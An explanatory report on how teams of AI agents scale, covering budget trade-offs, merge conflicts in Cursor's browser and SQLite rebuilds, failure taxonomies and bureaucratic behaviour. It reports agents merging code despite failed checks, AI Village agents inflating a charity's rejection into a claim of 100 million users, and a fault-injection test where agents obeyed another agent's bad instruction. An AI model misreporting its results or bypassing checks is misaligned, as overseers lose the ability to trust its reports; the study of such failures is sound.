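*An Exact Generate–Transform Decomposition of Small-LLM Team Scaling* (2026) found that token use varied by a factor of 2.1 between team designs with nominally equal budgets. No design performed best across all the paper's models and tasks, and most stopped improving early.

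### When a second attempt beats more time

After one agent has worked for six hours, a developer can let it continue for another six or pay for a second agent. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares these options on a machine-learning task. Single agents scored 52.0 on average after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Teams of two that shared a forum scored 57.4 after six hours, at the same total cost as a single agent running for 12.

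Two agents that never communicated did just as well. The better of the two scored 57.6 on average, so the gain came from having a second attempt. Sharing may have helped at larger budgets. At 120 agent-hours, the best team scored 75.5 and the best independent agent 71.4. But 75.5 was the best of only ten team runs, and a smoothed estimate from the same data puts the independent agents slightly ahead.

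On some tasks, a team has beaten a lone agent by a wide margin at the same price. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 speed up a piece of code for an AMD chip. For $300, the single agent made it 1.65 times as fast and the team 2.13 times. On a second task, making a language model run faster on Macs, the two were nearly tied at $200, with gains of 4.7% and 5.6%. The team kept going and reached 8.3% after spending $509. That task started from software that a team had already made 3.2 times as fast, so there may have been little left to improve.

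*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) also reports that a group beat isolated agents with the same brief, quota and tools in a search for materials models with unusual quantum properties. It attributes this to the breadth of the search and to agents recombining ideas and building on each other's findings. However, the paper appears to compare groups of up to 48 agents with only two isolated agents, and the best of 48 would usually beat the best of two even if the agents never communicated.

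### Results that only a team reached

The newsletter Understanding AI reports that in a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, teams of agents scored higher on certain benchmarks than individual agents with plenty of time and resources, and only the team finished one of the tasks. These results suggest that teams can improve results as well as save time.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Agents that could communicate solved 3.3 to 3.6 times as many games as the same number of agents working separately. Teams also needed fewer tokens to reach any given solve rate above 1%. Three separate agents used 2.7 times as many tokens as a team of three, and five separate agents used 2.1 times as many as a team of five. The separate agents did not reach the teams'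 final solve rate at any budget tested.

In these games, one agent's discovery helps the whole team. If an agent learns that a red tile opens a door, its teammates don't have to use moves finding that out. An agent making a second attempt without communication would have to learn the rule again.

In the same paper, on two of the games, a team of five agents did better than a single agent with five times the usual number of moves, at every level after the first. But when the five had to share the moves normally allowed to one agent, they did worse than the single agent. Each had only a fifth of the usual moves, which was probably too few to learn much worth sharing.

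This result helps reconcile the fixed-budget studies. Kim and colleagues allowed only a few thousand reasoning tokens per task, and Tran and Kiela found that teams caught up only after the single agent had stopped improving. An agent that is still making good progress should usually keep the budget. Once its progress slows, a second agent may make better use of the same tokens. The point at which adding an agent helps depends on the task, and a developer can find it only by testing.

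### From one agent to 100

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, reports runs with one to 100 agents that did not have to split a fixed budget. According to Understanding AI, most of the improvement came between one agent and ten, and the gains after that were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than ten or 30, but those smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

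A hundred agents working for two hours use 200 agent-hours. If ten agents needed eight hours to reach the same score, they would use 80. A developer who can wait eight hours would then save 60% of the compute by using the smaller group, but this isn't an option if only two hours are left.

Teams of agents can use more compute to get a better result without finishing sooner. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams with four or five workers wrote better programs than a single agent but cost more and took longer. A single agent made about 20 tool calls (actions such as running a test) per task, while the teams made between 44 and 140.

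### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most famous use of a very large group of agents is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether solutions to the equations of fluid motion always stay smooth in three dimensions. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a century of work for one agent at the same rate.

People also did some of the coordinating. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which appears to describe this run, reports that researchers chose which variant of the problem each group got, moved agents between problems and carried insights from one group to another. No one tried the problem with a single agent. We therefore can't tell from this run what the other 9,999 agents added, or how far the groups would have got without human direction.

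Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI, thinks the size of the group contributed very little to the result. In interviews quoted by Understanding AI, he said "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and pointed to the strength of the underlying model, which OpenAI had not released. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, and that he had no evidence the larger number was necessary. OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive. Brown has a reason to praise the model because his employer sells models, but he is also playing down his own field of research.

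OpenAI announced the proof in September 2026, too recently for the Clay Mathematics Institute to have confirmed it. The institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require general acceptance among mathematicians and a two-year wait after publication. Even a confirmed proof would show only that this combination of model, agents and human guidance had worked.

### How quickly the returns fall

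Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ, the parallelisation exponent, is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He considers this close to economists' estimates for human teams. At those values, ten times as many agents work 3.2 to 5 times as fast, and each result takes 2 to 3.2 times as much compute.

Applying Ord's range to the Navier–Stokes run puts numbers on Brown's guess. A group of 1,000 agents would have needed about 12 to 18 days, compared with less than four for 10,000, but would have used a third to a half of the compute. A single agent would have needed between one and just over six years. These estimates assume that λ stays the same from one agent to 10,000, which is unlikely in most systems, and that a single agent could keep making progress for years.

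Naam expects much steeper losses. He accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but argues that they barely raise the difficulty of the problems a model can solve. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.1, doubling output takes 1,024 times as many agents. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output, so going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 adds as much as going from one to ten. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams fits a logarithmic curve or an even flatter one.

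He is arguing against forecasts in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, for example, assumes that twice as much research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, far above anything Ord estimates. Naam also points out that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments. These figures are a useful warning against treating activity as progress, but they don't measure λ, because the number of tokens isn't the number of agents, and experiments also need chips and time.

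Ord's and Naam's numbers differ more than their views do. λ describes how quickly a group makes progress, while Naam is mostly concerned with how far it can get. The Opus 5.5 runs fit both views, since 100 agents were faster but ten eventually caught up. Benchmark scores also somewhat exaggerate the flattening, because a score can't rise above 100% even if the agents would keep improving on harder tasks. Naam calls the experiments imperfect and expects to revise his view as more data arrive.

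Measurements of output as groups grow also suggest diminishing returns. *Avalon-M1* fitted power laws to organisations of agents and found that code output grew more slowly than the number of agents, while public communication grew faster. It also cites work by Qian and colleagues on more than a thousand agents, in which results followed a logistic curve, rising steeply and then levelling off.

### When speed becomes capability

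When time is short, a faster group can finish work that a slower one can't. If the railway's ticket program fails two hours before a holiday sale, ten agents that could repair it by the next morning would be too late. The two-hour results for Opus 5.5 measure this kind of advantage.

Adding agents could speed up AI research and so lead to more capable agents, even if it never improved the current ones. According to Understanding AI, a group of agents that runs experiments on training methods doesn't get smarter itself, but the next model may.

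The agents would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. If waiting takes a third of the research time, then by Amdahl's law, adding agents can make the research at most three times as fast. Brown doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up in AI research any time soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold one. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, which is Naam's objection.

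λ may rise as models get better at working together. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents broke their concentration, while OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents. The 260 combinations in Kim and colleagues' main comparison included no model newer than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the losses measured there may overstate those of the latest models. But better models also solve more tasks alone, which leaves less for a team to add. Nobody has yet measured which effect is stronger.

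Forecasts usually estimate how quickly technology increases the supply of research effort. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that they should also estimate how quickly it improves our ability to use more effort at once. A developer could begin to measure this by giving successive models the same task and the same total budget, first with one agent and then with ten and 100. If the larger groups' results get closer to the single agent's with each new model, then λ, which represents this ability, is rising.

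## What goes wrong when many agents change the same work?

Agents can search for things side by side without interfering with one another, but when they build something together, each agent keeps changing what the others rely on. Anthropic published one experiment of each kind in August 2026.

### Searching and building

A team of 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview searched open-source projects for security flaws and found 266, using 27 million tokens. Anthropic also ran independent agents, each assigned a part of the code to search, and they found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The team used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, while the independent agents used about 310,000.

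Much of this gap probably came from where the agents looked. Anthropic had told the independent agents to focus on the core directories of each project, and about half of the flaws the team found were elsewhere. Anthropic judges that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw within the core directories. The team could search wherever flaws were easiest to find, and its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and the team missed nine that the independent agents found. But when one agent missed a flaw, the other 44 could carry on as before.

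In the building experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game for people to play on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes to the shared version of the program through pull requests.

Anthropic tracked the merged fraction, which is the share of pull requests merged into the shared version by the end, and code sharing, which measures how much agents worked on the same files. To calculate code sharing, Anthropic took the proportion of each of an agent's files that other agents wrote. It then averaged these proportions for each agent, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote a larger share, and reported the median agent's score.

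Suppose an agent on the ticket program wrote 90% of the refunds file and 10% of the payments file, and others wrote the rest. The agent's score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that wrote 10% of every file it worked on would score 0.9, and one that worked only on files that no one else changed would score zero.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fraction of pull requests that were merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merged fraction with relatively high code sharing.

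Neither metric measures quality. A group could merge every pull request by writing 80 unrelated programs. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that no human player could follow. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them CEO, hardly changed the results. Sonnet 5's scores suggest that newer models can share files without blocking one another, but not yet that this improves what they make.

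### Two good changes can make a bad program

Programmers usually combine their changes with Git, software that records every version of the code. Each saved set of changes is called a commit. If two commits change different parts of a file, Git can usually merge them automatically. If they change the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and a person or an agent has to decide what the combined code should be.

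When N agents rewrite the same file at the same time, the first change goes in cleanly and the other N−1 conflict. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports this pattern in scripted tests with 2 to 32 agents. Warnings made no difference to simultaneous edits because they always came after the edit, but they did help when one agent's work followed another's. When a planner scheduled the work beforehand, there were no conflicts at any group size, though agents that would have edited at the same time may have to wait. In Gunther's formula, the planner lowers β and may raise α.

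Changes can also merge without a conflict and still break the program. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent speeds it up by keeping a copy of each price, and makes the existing update function delete the copy when the price changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once but doesn't delete the copies. Each change works by itself, but with both in the program, a price can drop from 100 to 80 and the service will keep quoting 100.

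One experiment used tasks written around 12 functions from Django, a popular framework for building websites. A scripted change altered how a function worked while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs, even though Git reported no conflict. A short, accurate message about the other change rescued 82% of the runs. But when agents worked on pairs of tasks from Django's real history, only one run in 834 had this kind of failure. Reviewers and developers may already have made those changes compatible, so these results don't show how common the problem is in unreviewed work.

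*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents with separate requests from different people. Some requests were complementary, meaning the two pieces of code had to work together. Others, which the paper calls contradictory, required different edits to the same code but could both be satisfied. For example, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants the option to sort it in reverse. Each agent rewrites the same line to suit its own request, but the program needs a line that does both.

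A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded on 86% of the complementary pairs and 62% of the contradictory ones. Two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, succeeded on 57% and 16%. Telling each agent that the other existed didn't help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss while using more tokens. The agents generally wrote about the right things, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then built something else. Agents that took turns succeeded about half the time, but with 100 agents, each would have to wait for 99 others.

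*CooperBench* (2026) reports a similar loss with older models. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of its tasks, a rate around 50% lower than when one agent wrote both features.

All these tests deliberately use tasks that clash, but agents in public repositories also have many opportunities to conflict. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count in which 79% of 33,596 pull requests by agents were open at the same time as another agent's. In a sample of such pairs, 20% conflicted when the same AI product had written both pull requests, and 42% did when two different products had. The sample wasn't representative, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when pairs were compared only within the same repositories.

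### Cursor's web browser

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has tried to get hundreds of agents to work on one program. Its first large project was a web browser, which Cursor engineer Wilson Lin described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026.

Cursor's agents first worked without a hierarchy. They claimed tasks in a shared file, which they locked while editing so that no two agents could take the same task. But they held the lock too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents did about as much work as one to three. Replacing the lock with a simpler check reduced the waiting, but the agents then chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts of the browser.

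kiankyars (2026), an independent programmer, met a similar problem with only six agents and a much simpler database engine. Of the 154 commits they made, 84 (54.5%) did nothing but claim tasks or manage locks. Such commits are usually short, so they probably took much less than half of the tokens.

Cursor switched to a tree of planners with workers. It also tried an integrator, a single agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains that Cursor removed the integrator and let small errors into the shared code. When every commit had to be perfect, one typo could stop the whole group, and many agents would try to fix it at once and interfere with one another's changes.

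Lin told Willison (2026) in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. He said most commits had no merge conflicts because the planners divided the work well. In the demonstration, the browser loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN usably, if a little slowly.

The code was in poor shape. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) reports that outsiders got dozens of errors when they tried to build the browser, and that agents had merged recent changes despite failed checks. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees. Its parts depended so heavily on one another that changing one was likely to cause problems in others. The firm sells code analysis, so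 it has a reason to stress such problems, but its finding fits a group that put speed ahead of correctness.

### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

In July 2026, Cursor compared the old system with a new one on a different task: rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page SQLite manual but no internet access, source code or official tests. Cursor graded their versions with millions of database queries whose correct answers were known. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes five problems the new system was meant to fix.

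Sometimes two planners, unaware of each other, decided the same question differently. On the ticket program, one planner might have its workers store prices as whole cents while another has them stored as decimal dollars. Cursor changed the planners' instructions so that a planner must now make design decisions itself before it hands out work, and make sure that no two branches of the tree have to settle the same question.

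Even planners that knew about each other could still disagree, and then they kept reversing each other's edits. A better merging tool can't settle a disagreement about, for example, how prices should work. Cursor therefore had agents record their decisions in shared design documents. Any code that depends on a decision links to it, and the compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, checks the link. If two decisions contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the links show which code has to change as a result.

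Cursor also changed how it handles merge conflicts. In January, Lin wrote that workers could resolve conflicts themselves. By July he had concluded that they were bad at it, because a worker would have to stop and understand everything the other agent was doing. In practice, workers overwrote the other agent's change or dropped their own. Now a neutral agent resolves each conflict. Unlike the old integrator, it steps in only when changes conflict, so most work doesn't have to wait for it.

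Many conflicts happened in a few files that every agent needed to edit. Each agent added only a little, but no agent was responsible for keeping these files short, so they grew. In the new system, a worker can flag an overgrown file, which blocks further commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller ones.

The agents were also reluctant to change core code, even when it had to change. Lin attributes this to habits learned from working in codebases alongside people. Cursor now lets an agent deliberately make breaking changes to core code outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and each agent that runs into the error finds the comment and updates its own part.

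At the same time, Cursor also replaced Git with its own version control software and added reviewers that each saw something different, such as a worker's full record or only its output. It gave the agents a folder of lessons to maintain, with a limit on its length. Cursor's system puts the folder's main page into every new agent's context, whereas the AI Village agents wrote down what they learned and never went back to it.

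### Two runs of the same model

The difference was largest when Grok 4.5 was both planner and worker. The old run went so badly that Cursor paused it after about two hours.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | About 970 |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 when paused | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages (major parts of the program) | 54 | 9 |

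The old run made 70 times as many commits as the new one, but that count overstates its productivity. Three of its 54 packages were separate ones for SQL, the language of database queries, which suggests that planners had repeatedly ordered the same component. The new run settled on nine packages early and answered 80% of the test queries correctly after four hours.

The new system avoided conflicts mainly by making fewer commits. The old run had about one conflict per commit. If the new run kept up its pace for all four hours, it made about 1,900 commits, so it could still have had one conflict for every two commits. It also barely needed the speed of the new version control software, which can handle around 1,000 commits per second. The run averaged one every seven seconds, slower than the browser agents' peak on Git. Better division of the work seems more likely to explain the improvement,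 though Cursor didn't test the changes separately.

The other combinations of models also did better with the new system. After four hours, its scores ranged from 73% to 85%, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one, and every run of the new system later reached 100%. The old system also eventually passed all the tests with Claude Fable 5 as planner and Composer 2.5, a cheaper model made by Cursor, as worker. But its database engine had 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new system's, which leaves the next agent far more to read.

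### What the rebuilds cost

The runs cost from $1,339, with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, to $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and more than 90% in most. The GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, while the Composer workers cost $411. The Opus planners in the Composer run used a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two-thirds of the cost.

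Lin concludes that only a few decisions, such as how to divide the work, need an expensive model. But the choice of planner also affects what the workers cost. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, yet planning with it cost slightly less because it used far fewer tokens. The workers under Fable 5 then used several times as many tokens as those under Opus 4.8, and the whole run cost substantially more. This may be because Fable 5 left more for the workers to figure out, but one pair of runs isn't enough to establish that.

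### How far to trust the SQLite result

Cursor designed both systems, chose the test and sells tools for coding with agents. It appears to have run each combination of models once with each system. The old system's scores varied widely between models, so the Grok 4.5 run is the most dramatic case rather than a typical one. Because Cursor changed many things at once, we don't know which fixes were necessary.

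The task also had an unusually complete specification. Two planners are less likely to disagree when an 835-page manual already answers most of their questions, and a railway that orders a ticket program won't have such a manual. SQLite's public source code was also probably in the models' training data. That would have helped both systems, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes the 100% scores less impressive. The tests check the answers to queries, but not other things such as whether the database survives a power cut.

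Lin attributes the success to each agent being able to fill its context with one kind of work, since planners never write code and workers never plan. Testing that would require a comparison with a single agent. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone, but graded those runs only informally. It also wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model took the emphatic wording in the prompts too literally and fell into runaway spirals. Instructions that work for one model's planners may therefore need rewriting for another model.

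### Sorting the failures into types

The best-known taxonomy of failures in teams of agents is MAST, from Cemri, Pan and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It has 14 types of failure in three categories and is based on records from seven popular systems, which six experts helped to annotate. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists how often each type occurred in more than 1,600 records. By those figures, about 44% of failures came from the design of the system, 32% from misalignment between agents and 24% from poor checking of the work.

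Some of the failures described above fit the taxonomy well, and others hardly fit at all.

| Failure | Closest type in MAST | Share of failures in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planners order the same component three times | Repeating a step | 15.7% |
| Two agents agree on a design and one builds something else | Reasoning that doesn't match the action | 13.2% |
| Agents merge changes that fail their checks | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
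| A worker overwrites another agent's change | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| A file grows until everyone collides in it | None | – |
| Agents avoid core code that needs changing | None | – |

Most of the systems studied for MAST were small teams whose members took turns, so they had few chances to overwrite one another's work. In a group of hundreds of agents, the 1.9% figure would probably be much higher. An overgrown file is also hard to fit into MAST's categories because they cover mistakes that show up in the record of a run, and every agent that adds ten lines to the file may be doing its job correctly.

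Meiklejohn thinks failures between agents are the hardest to fix, because better prompts don't help and the system's structure has to change. Cursor's experience mostly supports him, since four of its five fixes involved new procedures or software. The exception was the fix for planners that unknowingly decided the same question, which Lin credits to prompting alone.

Later studies found cases that the 14 types don't cover neatly. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that were supposed to agree on a forecast drifted toward the midpoint, a failure that no single type describes. Researchers have also begun to cause failures deliberately. Meiklejohn describes MAS-FIRE, which inserted 15 kinds of fault into working teams. When it told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally, teams on GPT-5 did far worse than teams on DeepSeek-V3,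 apparently because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more faithfully. He also describes Silo-Bench, in which agents sent each other the right information but failed to combine it into an answer.

Failed debates between agents differ from successful ones mainly in whether the agents correct their mistakes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a new taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates and compared them with 500 successful ones. Mistakes were common in both groups, appearing in 91% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors were equally frequent in both, at 35%. But agents failed to correct an error in 94% of the failed debates, compared with 37% of the successful ones. Increasing a team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, while letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two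 sets of questions from 75% to 36%.

The debating agents in this study only had to agree on an answer, which is much simpler than keeping a shared program working, and most of them ran on fairly small models. Still, the result suggests that counting errors is a poor way to judge a group. Cursor's browser agents constantly introduced small errors, which Lin considered acceptable as long as other agents soon fixed them. In the old Grok 4.5 run, conflicts came faster and faster until Cursor stepped in.

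Other research goes beyond naming failures to finding the agent and the step that caused them. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) surveys these methods and notes that most rely on records of what the agents did, without considering which agents could communicate with which. These methods would work poorly on the most contested file in the old Grok 4.5 run, because 1,173 agents had edited it and removing any one of them would have made almost no difference.

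## Do organisations of AI agents become bureaucratic?

Developers often handle conflicts between agents the way companies handle conflicts between employees, by adding managers, reviewers and rules. These can help, as Cursor's planners did. But in a large organisation they can also take so much effort that little is left for the work itself, and recent reports describe the same problem in groups of agents.

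People call almost any slow organisation bureaucratic, so a developer needs specific signs to look for in the record of a run. One sign is that agents put procedure ahead of the goal, such as when agents on the ticket program perfect a template for bug reports while passengers still can't buy a return ticket. Another is a layer of planners that doesn't pass on a fact workers need. Approvals can also do more harm than the errors they prevent. And some work exists only to justify a role, as when an agent titled "compliance lead" writes reports that nobody uses.

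Whether an approval saves more tokens than it uses depends on the project. Suppose a reviewer uses 20,000 tokens to check a change, and a bug that slips through takes 300,000 tokens to repair later. If one change in 50 has such a bug and the reviewer catches half of them, each review saves an average of 3,000 tokens in repairs, for a net loss of 17,000. If one change in five has such a bug, each review saves an average of 30,000 tokens in repairs and is worth doing.

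### Why organisations form layers

The economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies exist when people could trade with one another instead. He answered that trading has its own costs. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate and agree a contract for each exchange, whereas an employer can tell an employee what to do next, within agreed limits. A company grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as arranging it on the market. A similar trade-off applies to AI agents. Two agents that negotiate over who edits the payments file use tokens on every message, while a planner can settle it in one.

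Coase explains why someone gives instructions, but not why there should be several layers of management. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) argues that layers exist because it would be wasteful for every worker to learn how to solve rare problems. Workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest up to specialists. If 20 workers each meet ten problems a day and can solve 95% of them, they pass up only ten a day in total, which one expert might handle.

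This reason is weaker for agents, because copies of one model share everything it learned in training. It still applies when models differ in price, as in Cursor's runs with an expensive planner and cheap workers, or when one agent has information in its context that the others lack.

### Why layers decay, and whether ambition is to blame

The sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An organisation needs its officials to behave predictably, so it teaches them to follow rules strictly. The officials come to treat following the rules as the aim, and then apply them to cases that the rule-makers never foresaw. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials held up Balchen's application for US citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years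 of continuous residence in the country.

The naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson joked in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available. He argued that bureaucracies grow because officials want subordinates rather than rivals, and because they make work for one another. Between 1914 and 1928, he noted, Britain's navy shrank from 62 large warships to 20, while the Admiralty, which ran it, grew from 2,000 officials to 3,569.

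In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Anthony Downs added the problem of distorted reports. Officials tend to pass up information that makes them look good and leave out the rest, and each layer filters it again. Leaders can protect themselves by getting the same information from several sources or by asking people at the bottom directly.

Agents have no careers to protect, but only some of these explanations need careers.

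| Explanation | Does it need self-interest? | Does it apply to agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions cost less than negotiation (Coase) | No | Yes |
| Experts handle rare problems (Garicano) | No | If agents differ in ability or information |
| Rules become the aim (Merton) | Partly: promotion rewards conformity, but habit can be enough | Yes, through habits from training |
| Officials want subordinates (Parkinson) | Yes | Not without a substitute for ambition |
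| Officials make work for one another (Parkinson) | No | Yes |
| Reports flatter the sender (Downs) | Usually | If something rewards a flattering report |
| Summaries leave things out | No | Yes |

Agents can produce flattering reports even without a promotion to win. Kozobarich describes AI Village agents that built a web page for checking whether people qualified for benefits, then offered it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful, and the claim grew as they reused it. By the end of the campaign, they claimed that Heifer's staff used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Wanting their campaign to succeed may have been enough to make the agents distort the record.

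Useful facts can also go unused in a group with no layers. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that should have led the group to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, while groups on other Claude models were right 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. People make the same mistake because discussions tend to centre on what everyone already knows.

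### How much intent survives delegation

Oliver Williamson, another economist, modelled the loss of control in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). In his model, each layer of delegation passes on a share α of the intentions it receives from above, so a share α^k of what the people at the top intended survives k layers. If each layer passes on 90%, about 66% survives four layers. The ticket program's tree, with one top planner, nine other planners and their workers, has two layers of delegation, so 81% would survive.

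In the model, each manager also has the same number of subordinates, s. Four layers of delegation reach s⁴ workers, who do as much useful work as (αs)⁴ workers would without any loss. With ten subordinates per manager and α = 0.9, 10,000 workers do the useful work of 6,561. Adding another layer still raises output, because ten times as many workers do nine times as much useful work. Williamson's firm stops growing when the extra output no longer pays for the extra wages.

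If ten times as many workers do nine times as much work, λ is about 0.95. Ord's estimates for groups of agents are between 0.5 and 0.7, so losing 10% of intent per layer explains only a small part of their inefficiency. With ten subordinates per manager, λ would fall to 0.6 if each layer passed on only about 40% of the intent.

Averages like these don't show which instructions were lost. Workers may do just as well without some background about the railway, but if a planner leaves out the rule that refunds must go back to the card used for payment, the refund system may be unusable even though 90% of the instructions arrived. In the model, lost information also can't be recovered, but a worker that can open the railway's original request doesn't have to depend on a planner's summary.

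### One piece of bone meal

In 2026, researchers at the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs tested agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build. They gave 50 agents, apparently all running on GPT-6.1 Sol, three hours to create a thriving civilisation. According to the Tom's Hardware article *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, and the group abandoned many of its early plans. The colony was cautious after that and survived, but it did not thrive.

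At one point, four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal, which makes crops grow faster, on one block of wheat. The approval wasted more than it could have saved, since the worst likely outcome of a mistake was one wasted piece of bone meal. The researchers said this felt similar to what they had seen while working with coding agents.

But the appointment occupied four agents for 11 minutes, which is 44 of the run's 9,000 agent-minutes, or about 0.5%. Tom's Hardware doesn't report how much of the remaining time was spent this way. The headline cites "paralyzing bureaucracy", but the zombies could also have made the colony cautious. The article mentions no comparison with a smaller group or a single agent, so the test illustrates bureaucratic behaviour well but is weak evidence that the group's size caused it.

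The researchers later had GPT agents play against Claude agents in a strategy game. The GPT teams, which the researchers compared to a hive, won six of seven games against Claude teams that had a leader but made decisions democratically. The teams ran on different models, so the result doesn't show that having a leader was a disadvantage.

### Planning in the AI Village

AI agents can create unnecessary procedure even when none of them has a job title. In one AI Village session, the agents got a tool for asking people to do things in the physical world. One agent proposed an artwork large enough to see from a satellite, and another suggested a scavenger hunt as a more feasible project. Within five minutes, the agents had added time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and a schedule covering 24 time zones. OpenAI's o3 began designing a flowchart and planned a dashboard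 to go with it. The agents praised one another's additions, and the project failed because it had grown too complicated.

Kozobarich also describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000. The agents had incentives to make policy but spent more time debating the process. They kept adding procedure after warning against getting bogged down in it.

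These episodes match the first sign of bureaucracy closely, but they don't show how common it is. Kozobarich watched the Village as an outside observer and chose telling moments from more than a year of runs, some with models that are now old. An agent working alone might also have overplanned the scavenger hunt. TerraLingua, a study she cites of agents in a simulated world, suggests another possible cause. Agents encouraged to be more creative produced more documents and other artifacts but put less effort into basics such as gathering resources. Developers may therefore get paperwork partly because their instructions favour visible output.

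### McEntire's four organisations

*The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026), a preprint by Jeremy McEntire, head of engineering at the holiday rental company Wander, argues that human and AI organisations fail for the same structural reasons. McEntire compared several ways of organising agents, and he describes the design in Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*. Under each arrangement, the agents had to build the same program, a set of seven connected services, with the same model and a budget of $50. McEntire fixed the scoring rules in advance.

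The scores below come from the biotechnology magazine GEN and McEntire's own account.

| Arrangement | How it worked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No coordination | 100% |
| Hierarchy | A coordinator was supposed to assign work to others | 64% |
| Shared artifacts | Eight agents coordinated only through the material they changed | 32% |
| Pipeline | Specialised agents worked in stages, with reviews between them | 0% |

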